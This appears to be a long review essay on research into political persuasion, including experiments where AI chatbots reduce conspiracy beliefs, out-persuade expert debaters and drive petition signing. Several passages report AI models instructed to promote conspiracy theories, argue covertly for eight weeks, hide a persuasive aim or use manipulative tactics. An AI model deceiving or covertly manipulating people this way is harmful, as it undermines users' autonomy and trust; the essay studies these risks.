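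There is little evidence for the "backfire effect", in which correcting a false belief strengthens it. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe that it did. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 topics with more than 10,000 people. They chose divisive issues, where backfire would be expected, but found no correction that backfired. Nyhan has since written that the effect is rare and doesn't explain why political misperceptions last.

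### Paying partisans to be accurate

Surveys will exaggerate how much partisans resist evidence if some of them give answers they don't believe. John Bullock and three colleagues tested this in 2015 by asking Americans politically charged factual questions, such as whether unemployment had risen under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. When the researchers also paid people a smaller amount for admitting they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%. Many people had apparently been answering to show support for their party or guessing in its favour.

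In 2018, Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood offered payment for correct answers to a version of Kahan's table problem. Some people who had given the politically convenient answer turned out to know the correct one and reported it when offered money. But those with an incentive to report an unwelcome result then became more biased in judging the study's credibility. They could accept the result and still keep their opinion by distrusting the people who had produced it.

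Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar found in 2021 that substantial gaps between the parties' answers remained even when people could earn money for being right, so many partisans do sincerely believe different things. But because friends judge people by what they say, part of the apparent resistance to evidence may come from people who accept it but are unwilling to say so.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

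Evidence can weaken even belief in conspiracy theories, which should be among the hardest beliefs to change because a believer can treat any contrary evidence as part of the cover-up. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. Participants then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, whose replies addressed those particular reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. It also fell among people who said the theory was important to how they saw the world.

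*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments that traced the effect mainly to the facts and evidence the AI supplied. The effect also held when people thought they were talking to a human expert. On that account, many believers could be persuaded by evidence but had never met anyone with the patience and knowledge to answer their reasons for believing.

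Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested whether talking to an AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories about recent events, when few facts are available. For older theories, such as those about the moon landings, an AI can draw on decades of rebuttals. They ran experiments in the days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 472 and 1,042 participants respectively, all of whom suspected a conspiracy. On a 100-point scale, talking to the AI reduced people's belief in their own theory by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and about 6 points more than reading a list of known facts.

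In conversations about the first attempt on Trump's life, the AI relied less on facts and more on urging people to wait until they knew more. Republicans started with stronger suspicions on average, but there was no reliable evidence that the conversations worked better for one party than the other. People who had talked to the AI about the first attempt were less likely to suspect concealment after a second attempt two months later, but there was no such effect in the equivalent test after Kirk's death, which asked about an attack on a church.

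An AI can also use the same method to spread conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then told an AI to argue either for the theory or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size was not statistically significant. GPT-4o with its safeguards had similar effects. Participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory.

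True claims still had some advantages over false ones. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. After a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by less than 5 points when arguing for a theory but still lowered it by 11 when arguing against one. Three of the four newer models in the last experiment, including Claude Opus 4.6, raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The fourth, GPT-5.2, usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it.

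These results don't show that an AI can talk a firm sceptic into a conspiracy theory, because Costello, Pelrine and colleagues deliberately chose undecided people, whose attitudes were probably weak. The 2024 study is better evidence about entrenched beliefs, but it only weakened them. Many conspiracy theories are also easier to give up than party positions, because someone who stops believing, for example, that the moon landings were faked may have no friends who mind.

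In the last experiment, people also wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points. After Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for one, that proportion rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people worry about their reputations when they share something that might be false. If so, other people's opinions can restrain what people say without stopping them from changing their beliefs, which is the gap in Kahan's argument.

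### Changed facts and unchanged loyalties

People can accept a correction without becoming less loyal to the politician it contradicts. In a study published in 2020, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood showed people a misleading claim about crime from Trump's speech at the 2016 Republican convention, and some of them also read a fact-check. Trump's supporters who read the fact-check had more accurate beliefs about crime afterwards, but their opinion of Trump was no lower.

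Trump supporters who still backed him after learning that a claim was wrong may have been protecting their loyalty, but they could also have had many other reasons for supporting him that the correction didn't affect. A razor buyer may have only one reason to prefer a brand, such as a belief that it gives fewer nicks, so disproving that belief may win the sale. Persuading a supporter to leave a party would mean dealing with many beliefs about both parties, and with friendships that don't depend on any of those beliefs.

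The conspiracy experiments also fit this pattern. Party made little or no difference to how much people changed their belief in a particular claim, and in the four experiments on promoting and rebutting theories, a person's politics did not reliably predict how easily the AI persuaded them. Trust in AI was a much better predictor. People who trusted it more changed their beliefs more, in whichever direction it argued.

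### When the chatbot seems to be on the other side

AI may currently persuade partisans partly because they don't see it as an opponent. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek in which people all read the same message contradicting their view on a policy. Those who thought an AI had written it were more open to it than those who thought a person had. They saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

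DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what happens when people stop seeing it that way. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Everyone had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which tried to change that belief and had instructions not to make up evidence. Beforehand, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups:

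- One group read no warning.
- Another read that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a direction.
- A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed.
- The last group read the same warning about training data, along with facts about Sam Altman's political donations and statements. They also saw a photograph of Altman with a prominent politician from the other party.

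Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28%, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%. It also lowered the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. The warning about training data alone reduced persuasion by 23%. The general warning about bias made no detectable difference, so people weren't just reacting to being told that AI makes mistakes.

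People who read the strongest warning also wrote and argued more during the conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison take this as a sign of motivated reasoning, because people who merely distrusted the AI might have ignored it. That is plausible, but a reasonable person who learns that an adviser favours one side would also ask harder questions.

Other results fit ordinary distrust at least as well as party loyalty. If people were defending their party, the warning should have had more effect on strong partisans and on people whose mistaken belief matched their party's position. The researchers found no significant difference in either case, although the study may have been too small to detect a modest one. The warning could have made people think the AI was choosing its facts selectively, which would be a sensible reason to give those facts less weight.

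GPT-4.1 could offer the same evidence in every group, but a few sentences about its politics reduced its persuasive effect by more than a quarter. Partisans may therefore resist a message more because of who seems to be behind it than because of the evidence in it. This gives anyone who wants to protect their supporters from a persuasive AI an easy defence, which is to attack its neutrality without answering its arguments. The defence is far from complete, because more than a fifth of people reversed their view even after the strongest warning. It would also work against an AI that was telling the truth, as GPT-4.1 had instructions to do here.

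## How far political opinions move, and for how long

Three rounds of conversation with GPT-4.1 changed some partisans' minds about questions such as rent control. A campaign also needs the new opinion to last until election day and affect how people vote, which human campaigners rarely achieve in a general election. In experiments, AI systems now shift opinions further than human persuaders do, but most of the shift fades within months. Few people choose to have such conversations outside experiments.

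### Campaigns and doorstep conversations

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments in which real campaigns tried to win votes through mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising. They then ran nine more with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. In both sets, the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Their best guess for television and online advertising is also zero, though they had less evidence on those.

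Kalla and Broockman argue that the campaigns had little effect because by election day voters have already heard from the news whatever they care to remember, and can infer most of the rest from the party label. Few Americans now hold opinions that pull them towards the other party, so a leaflet about a candidate's popular policies mostly repeats what people already know. The common explanation that rival campaigns cancel each other out can't account for these results, because the researchers chose at random which voters to contact, and the other side didn't know who they were.

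The exceptions fit this explanation. Campaigns did persuade voters in primaries and on ballot measures, where there is no party label to follow. Contacting voters many months before a general election also had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but that effect faded before election day. The same tactics usually had no effect, even at first, when campaigns used them close to the election.

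Campaigns also had some success against candidates with unusually unpopular positions, if they invested heavily in finding the voters who would object. Working America ran experiments early in the campaign to learn which groups responded, then concentrated on those groups. Kalla and Broockman report in a summary for campaigners that, in one state, this approach won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition.

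Canvassers have had longer-lasting effects when they tried to change an attitude instead of a vote. In deep canvassing, the canvasser asks for the voter's opinion and listens without judging it, and the two swap stories about relevant experiences, such as being treated as an outsider. In 2016, Broockman and Kalla published an experiment with 501 voters in Miami. Some had a ten-minute conversation of this kind about transgender people, and the others talked about recycling. The first group had more favourable attitudes to transgender people for at least three months. They also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after the researchers showed them opposing arguments.

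The same researchers later ran an experiment on attitudes to immigrants to test which part of the conversation mattered. Arguments alone had no effect. When canvassers added the exchange of stories, attitudes shifted by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. That would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile, a small change for a method that needs trained people on doorsteps. But the result shows that a single conversation can have some lasting effect on an attitude with moral weight.

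### Conversations about candidates

In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could shift voters' preferences between candidates. Before the 2024 American presidential election, voters wrote down the reasons for their preference, then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that was given those reasons. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris.

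Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved just over 2 points towards Trump. Chatbots that agreed with people made their preferences stronger. By contrast, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that GPT-4 could not make people more confident of their policy views, although preferring a candidate more strongly is not the same as being surer about a policy.

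The effects were larger where voters probably had less settled opinions. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. PsyPost reports a shift of nearly 15 points among people who had been sceptical of a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Americans had spent nearly a decade forming opinions of Trump, while many Massachusetts voters had presumably thought little about psychedelics. We would expect this pattern if attitude strength limits persuasion, but the experiments also differed in country, timing and electoral system, so they are only a rough test of that idea.

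These results do not necessarily contradict Kalla and Broockman's, because the studies measured different things. A Trump supporter who moves from 5 to 9 on a scale of support for Harris will still vote for Trump. Lin and colleagues measured most of their effects straight after the conversation, and early campaign contact also appears to work when its effects are measured that soon. Their participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a canvasser has to reach people who may not open the door.

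The chatbots persuaded people much less when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Some of the chatbots' factual claims were wrong, with more errors on one side than the other. Nature Asia quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when the models have instructions to be truthful. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so they had a chance to be on their guard.

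### Conversations about policies

Early chatbots were no better at changing policy opinions than ordinary campaign material. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked 5,198 people whether unauthorised immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that American state colleges charge local residents. Some talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was given a prompt based on training materials from earlier experiments on persuasive conversations, including deep canvassing. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher talking about students who couldn't afford college.

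A chatbot and a video each raised support by about 13 percentage points. On a five-point scale of support for immigrants' benefits, the chatbot moved people by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, about 57% of each effect remained. Telling people that the chatbot was human made no difference. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three policies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

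*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports two experiments that together covered seven leading models and 19,145 people. Overall, these newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements.

The largest study of AI and policy opinions is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which Kobi Hackenburg led at the UK AI Security Institute. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Opinions moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale on average, enough to take someone from mild opposition to neutrality. Simon notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message.

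Extra training in persuasion and instructions to fill the conversation with information both made models more persuasive, but tailoring arguments to a person's views and background added little. This matters because many fears about AI and elections, like earlier fears about the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, assume that a persuader who knows enough about you can find an argument you can't resist. Argyle (2025) also found that a single generic message did about as well as messages customised to each reader, or as interaction designed to make people think harder. A good argument for a policy seems to work on many different people, so an AI can persuade them without knowing much about them.

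### AI against expert persuaders

The best AI systems now persuade people more effectively than skilled humans do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

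The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. They also included professional canvassers, random members of the public, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The most successful could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
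|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They improved by about a point, but the gain was not statistically significant. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

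Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders. Switching sides can reflect a small change, since an opponent who starts at 45 needs to move only six points to become a supporter at 51. Some would also have crossed the midpoint without persuasion, because people often answer the same question differently when asked twice. The AI's lead of 16.5 percentage points over the humans is better evidence than the 48% alone, since these problems affect both groups.

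The AI's main advantage appears to be speed. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The limits also reduced the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. That figure is for group averages and would be much lower for individual conversations.

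*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, does not necessarily contradict this. Telling the AI to be brief cut its claims by about a third without detectably weakening its effect, although removing facts altogether did weaken it. But each additional claim seems to add less than the one before. If we fit a curve of that kind to the AI's loss of 4.2 points when its claims fell by two thirds, cutting them by one third should produce a loss of only about 1.5 points. Comparisons in *Just the Facts* were uncertain by about four points in either direction, too much to detect a loss that small.

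It isn't clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little evidence, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that convinces a particular person. People might also treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, a cue of the kind that Petty and Cacioppo expect to influence people who aren't thinking hard. Some results fit that last explanation. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard more of them were hardly more likely to say that their partner had made things up. But people who think hard could also be fooled if they lack the relevant knowledge.

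Facts were persuasive here, even though arguments alone had failed on immigration at the doorstep. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, values or careful listening were no more effective than those who relied on facts. The topics, the written format and the participants all differed from deep canvassing, so this doesn't show that storytelling is ineffective. A canvasser also couldn't present 37 claims in a doorstep conversation and keep the listener's attention.

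### What remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same positions again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 people who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had registered their plans in advance for the main experiments, but not for this follow-up.

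In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. If it kept fading at that rate, about 1% would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten, but the later study found that 14% remained. The two studies used different models and topics, so we can't join their results into a single curve, but together they suggest that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts.

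The share of the AI's effect that lasted was at least as large as the humans' share, so there was no sign that its rapid, fact-filled messages left people with shallow opinions that faded faster than those formed while talking to a slower human. This evidence is weak because so little of either effect remained. But some did remain, which suggests that participants weren't just pretending to agree to please the researchers.

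The AI's large initial effect may shrink to about what a good canvasser can achieve. The remaining 1.9 points would be nearly 0.08 standard deviations if people's ratings had a standard deviation of about 25 points, which would be unsurprising on a 100-point scale. That would match the effect of deep canvassing about immigration, done in doorstep conversations, after four months.

### A two-point shift in a close election

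Suppose a candidate in a state with a million voters is trailing by 5,000 votes, or half a percentage point. Each voter who switches from the leader to the trailing candidate narrows the gap by two votes, so 2,500 switches would close it. If 1.9% of the people who talked to an AI months earlier switched because of it, the campaign would have needed about 132,000 conversations, with roughly one in eight of the state's voters.

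Getting voters to talk with an AI would be hard. Tadepalli reports that in one 2026 campaign that used AI to text voters, only 1.7% replied. At that rate, texting every voter in an electorate of one million would start 17,000 conversations and lead about 320 people to switch candidates, changing the margin by about 650 votes. That is enough to decide an extremely close election, such as the 2000 presidential race in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes out of almost six million, but not most others.

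Even this estimate is generous, because a 1.9-point shift on a policy scale doesn't mean that 1.9% of people change their vote. Someone might become slightly keener on a higher minimum wage and still support a candidate who opposes it. Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that few people would switch candidates.

An AI could achieve more by talking to people just before they vote, because the effect would have little time to fade. In a general election, however, voters are hardest to move at that point. Ballot measures are more vulnerable because people vote directly on a policy, usually without a party label to guide them. If an AI could move sceptics by 15 points on psychedelics in the last week before a vote, and the other side didn't counter it, it might decide the result with far fewer conversations. Researchers haven't tested whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from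 fading.

### Getting people to have the conversation

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers assigned people to see a message they might never have encountered or finished by choice. Chen and colleagues, following Zaller, distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. Assigned exposure guarantees reception, so such experiments measure only acceptance.

Chen and colleagues estimate that, including the cost of getting people's attention, persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. They also conclude that campaigns could expand traditional methods much more easily than chatbot persuasion. Simon thinks that winning attention is now the harder part of persuasion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, add that studies that enforce exposure don't account for whether people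 regard AI campaigning as legitimate. People who don't may refuse to talk to a campaign's chatbot.

Once a conversation starts, though, people often continue it. Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, who had already signed up for a study, stayed for seven exchanges on average, although they could have left after two without losing any pay. In the texting campaign that Tadepalli describes, between 10% and 20% of the few voters who replied were still engaged an hour or more later.

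A company could try to persuade people through a chatbot they already use, without having to text them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested this on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

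Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. When the researchers counted only whether people supported the policy, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. They conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the threat to democracy, because users don't have to sit through a chatbot's argument about politics.

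This is the best evidence so far on how assigned exposure affects the results, but the covert chatbot faced several disadvantages. It had to wait for users to bring up economic policy, which most people probably don't discuss with a chatbot very often, and it had to argue subtly enough to avoid notice. The open conversation came at the end of the experiment, so its effect had less time to fade. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if a chatbot regularly brought up politics itself, although users would be more likely to notice and object to that.

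The covert effect may also have been zero. If the three groups were about the same size, each had roughly a thousand people, too few to measure a difference of one percentage point precisely. If the effect was real, it would still matter on a close question if the chatbot had tens of millions of users. But a company that tried this would take a large risk for a small gain, because a single leak could expose it.

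### The 2026 midterms and influence operations

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as it is in experiments, we should see the results by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. If the advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

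Some campaigns also used AI to converse with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who said he was "personally pretty against AI", decided to use chatbots to text voters. Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day using campaign-approved material. They record what voters care about and are sometimes used to persuade them. The low reply rate that Tadepalli cites suggests that most voters ignored the messages.

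Foreign governments have done no better, as far as anyone can tell. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five campaigns, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

This is strong evidence against the idea that anyone with a good model can now swing an election, but much weaker evidence against smaller effects, which national results can't isolate. At Chen and colleagues' price of $100 per persuaded voter, $187 million would persuade fewer than two million people, and recent midterms have drawn more than 100 million voters. An effect that small could easily go unnoticed within a four-point polling error. Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements.

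Most of the money was also spent on advertisements, whereas the striking experimental results come from conversations. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that human-made advertisements don't change votes in general elections either. The AI-generated ones may therefore have failed more because they were advertisements than because AI made them.

The influence operations that OpenAI reports are a biased sample, since it can report only the ones it catches. An operation that won people's trust by behaving like an ordinary user would be harder to find than one whose accounts talked only to each other. A list of detected failures therefore can't rule out successful operations, though that is no reason to assume they exist.

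Tadepalli also suggests that people who volunteer for these experiments don't hold their beliefs very strongly. That may be true of some, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would never join such a study might respond differently. But the AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among participants who initially disagreed with its position, so it wasn't just persuading people who were already sympathetic.

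### What nobody has tried to change

AI conversations have moved policy opinions much further than party loyalty, but researchers have hardly tested party loyalty. None of the AI experiments above tried to make people leave their party. The closest is Lin and colleagues' study of candidates, but people can warm to one opposing candidate without coming close to changing parties. Even in that study, the shift among Americans was less than half as large as in Canada and Poland.

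To test whether conversations change party loyalty, researchers would need to ask people which party they identified with before a series of conversations and again a year later, with an election in between. They would also need to recruit committed partisans and let them hear counterarguments from their friends and party. That would be expensive, and many people would object to an experiment that tried to change participants' politics permanently.

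Some studies have measured how people feel about their political opponents, which is closer to loyalty than to a policy opinion. In Argyle's experiments, AI messages moderated some people's views but had weaker and less consistent effects on how fairly they were willing to treat the other side. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter had 811 Americans discuss support for Ukraine with a chatbot that either argued for a more moderate position or agreed with them. Those who talked to the moderating chatbot ended up about 20 percentage points less divided than those who talked to the agreeable one, and the effect lasted at least a month. Part of that gap may exist because the agreeable chatbot made people more extreme. The conversations worked equally well on liberals and conservatives and helped them better understand people who disagreed with them, but most measures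 of hostility between the two sides barely changed.

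## The difference between changing an opinion and getting an action

A voter whose opinion of the minimum wage moves ten points after talking to a chatbot may never act on it, while someone whose opinion hasn't moved at all may sign a petition because a chatbot asked. Campaigns usually need signatures, donations or votes, and the conversations that change opinions most don't necessarily produce the most of these.

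### Why people don't act on their opinions

In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was common in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the country with a Chinese couple. Only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. LaPiere later wrote to the same businesses asking whether they would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90% of those that replied said no. The people who answered the letters may not have been the ones who served the couple, but it is also harder to refuse polite customers in person than by letter.

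Someone who thinks her city should plant more trees may do nothing about it for many reasons. Going to a council meeting would take up an evening. Perhaps nobody has ever asked her to sign anything, or she deletes campaign emails out of habit. Her neighbours may want the space for parking. She may also intend to write to the council and then forget. These obstacles are separate from her opinion about trees, so a persuader who removes one may get her to act without changing her mind.

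Social pressure can also push people to act. Before a 2006 primary election in Michigan, the political scientists Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a letter that listed which of their neighbours had voted in past elections and promised an updated list afterwards. The letter gave no reason to prefer one candidate to another. Turnout was 37.8% in households that received it and 29.7% in households that got no letter.

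Opinions predict actions better when researchers ask about the action itself. In 1979, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard reported that women's attitudes to birth control in general barely predicted whether they took the pill over the next two years (a correlation of 0.08). The women's attitudes to taking the pill during those two years predicted use much better (0.57).

Even people who intend to act often don't. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions to do something. Intentions rose by an average of 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36.

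### Signatures without converts

Suppose 4,000 of a town's 10,000 adults want the library to open on Sundays, and the rest object or don't care. Without a campaign, 5% of the supporters would sign a petition for Sunday opening, and nobody else would.

One campaign texts every adult a deadline and a link to the petition for Sunday opening. The share of supporters who sign rises from 5% to 25%, and nobody's opinion changes. Another campaign sends everyone a well-argued case for Sunday opening, which persuades 300 people. Only 5% of these new supporters sign, because they are as busy and forgetful as the old ones.

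| | Adults in favour | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 40% | 200 |
| Link and deadline | 40% | 1,000 |
| Well-argued case | 43% | 215 |

The link and deadline have a persuasion rate of 8.2%, although they haven't changed anyone's opinion. This is mobilisation, which means getting people to act on a view they already hold. A researcher who measured only opinions would conclude that the texts had failed. If the council debates any petition with 1,000 signatures, the library's friends should send the link. If the town is going to hold a referendum, they need more supporters and a way of getting them to vote.

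Mobilisation also depends on how many supporters there already are. If only 100 people wanted Sunday opening, reminding people to sign could not produce 1,000 honest signatures.

Real campaigns use the same approach. Coppock, Guess and Ternovski (2015), in *When Treatments are Tweets*, ran two field experiments with the Twitter followers of an advocacy organisation. Private messages made followers much more likely to sign an online petition, while public tweets had no effect. People who follow an advocacy organisation presumably agree with it already, so the messages probably gained most of the extra signatures by mobilising supporters rather than changing opinions.

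### The petition experiments

The best evidence on AI and political action comes from two experiments with 14,779 British adults, which Hackenburg and colleagues ran in September 2025 and March 2026. They randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, such as the Electoral Reform Society's call for seats in parliament to match how people vote. Participants rated their support for the petition and the organisation behind it, then talked to a leading AI model for about seven minutes. The model had instructions to get participants to sign without revealing that aim. A control group talked to an AI about something non-political, such as recycling.

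Signing took a little effort. People who agreed to sign went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, accepted future emails from the organisation and clicked a button. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second used newer models, some different petitions, and strategies designed to produce action, so it isn't clear which of these explains the larger effect.

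The first experiment also measured three other actions.

| Action | Cost to the participant | Effect of the AI conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | A little time, and future emails | +12.8 points |
| Leaving money they had raised with the petition's organisation instead of switching it to another charity | Nothing | +11.3 points |
| Giving away part of a bonus of 50p to £4 | Their own money | +4.9 points (about 8p) |
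| Clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money | Tedious work | +2.3 clicks |

The effects were smaller for the more demanding actions, but the greater demands may not be the main reason, because the AI had been trying to get a signature, not money or clicks. The extra clicks also came partly from a single petition, on child poverty, and were no longer statistically significant without it.

Google DeepMind researchers found a similar difference between signing and giving. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), they asked 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some discussed their topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, and the rest read one-sided arguments on cards.

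On policy, the AI changed more opinions than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but it had no clear effect on donations. On investments, it made people more willing to stake a bonus on their chosen strategy, but no more willing to consult a financial adviser. On supplements, it reversed more people's preferences when instructed to use manipulative tactics, but had no clear effect on either action measured.

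The policy result is weaker evidence of mobilisation than it looks. Akbulut and colleagues offered each person a petition that matched their final opinion and counted signatures for the AI's side. An AI that changed more opinions would therefore have collected more signatures even if it made no one more willing to sign.

### Which conversations produced signatures

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies. One gave people facts about the issue, and another gave them evidence that individual actions make a difference. A third appealed to empathy and outrage, a fourth asked people to imagine regretting that they hadn't acted, and a fifth described them as the kind of person who acts on their values. A sixth led people through increasingly specific commitments, and a seventh helped them plan when and how to act. The last let the AI choose how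 to combine the other seven.

The combined strategy raised signing by 23.7 points, the planning strategy by 21.2 and the strategy of increasing commitments by 20.6. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. In the first experiment, facts about the issue had raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but had raised signing by nearly the same amount (12 points, compared with 13 for other prompts).

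In the first experiment, the conversations that people said taught them the most also changed attitudes the most (correlation 0.87), but the correlation between reported learning and the effect on signing was statistically indistinguishable from zero (−0.15). The same research group has found that AI changes policy opinions mainly by supplying a lot of information, but these results don't show that information changes actions in the same way.

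The conversations also changed attitudes mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while producing extra signatures mostly among those who had. A campaign could therefore change attitudes in one group and gain signatures from another, much like the two library campaigns combined.

In the first experiment, the researchers counted people as supporters only if they had scored above 5 on a seven-point scale. Some "non-supporters" were therefore neutral or mildly in favour, so the result doesn't mean that the AI converted the petitions' opponents. The analysis was also exploratory, although the researchers checked that the result wasn't simply due to supporters having no room left on the scale to become more favourable.

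### How much a missing correlation can show

Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. Such a link would be expected if changing attitudes produced the signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. They conclude that researchers may learn little about which kinds of AI persuasion change behaviour from studies that measure only attitudes.

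Fifteen and eight are small samples for estimating a correlation. By the usual formula, the first result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second with one from about −0.6 to 0.8. The experiments would probably have detected a relationship as strong as the one between learning and attitudes, but they could easily have missed a moderate one.

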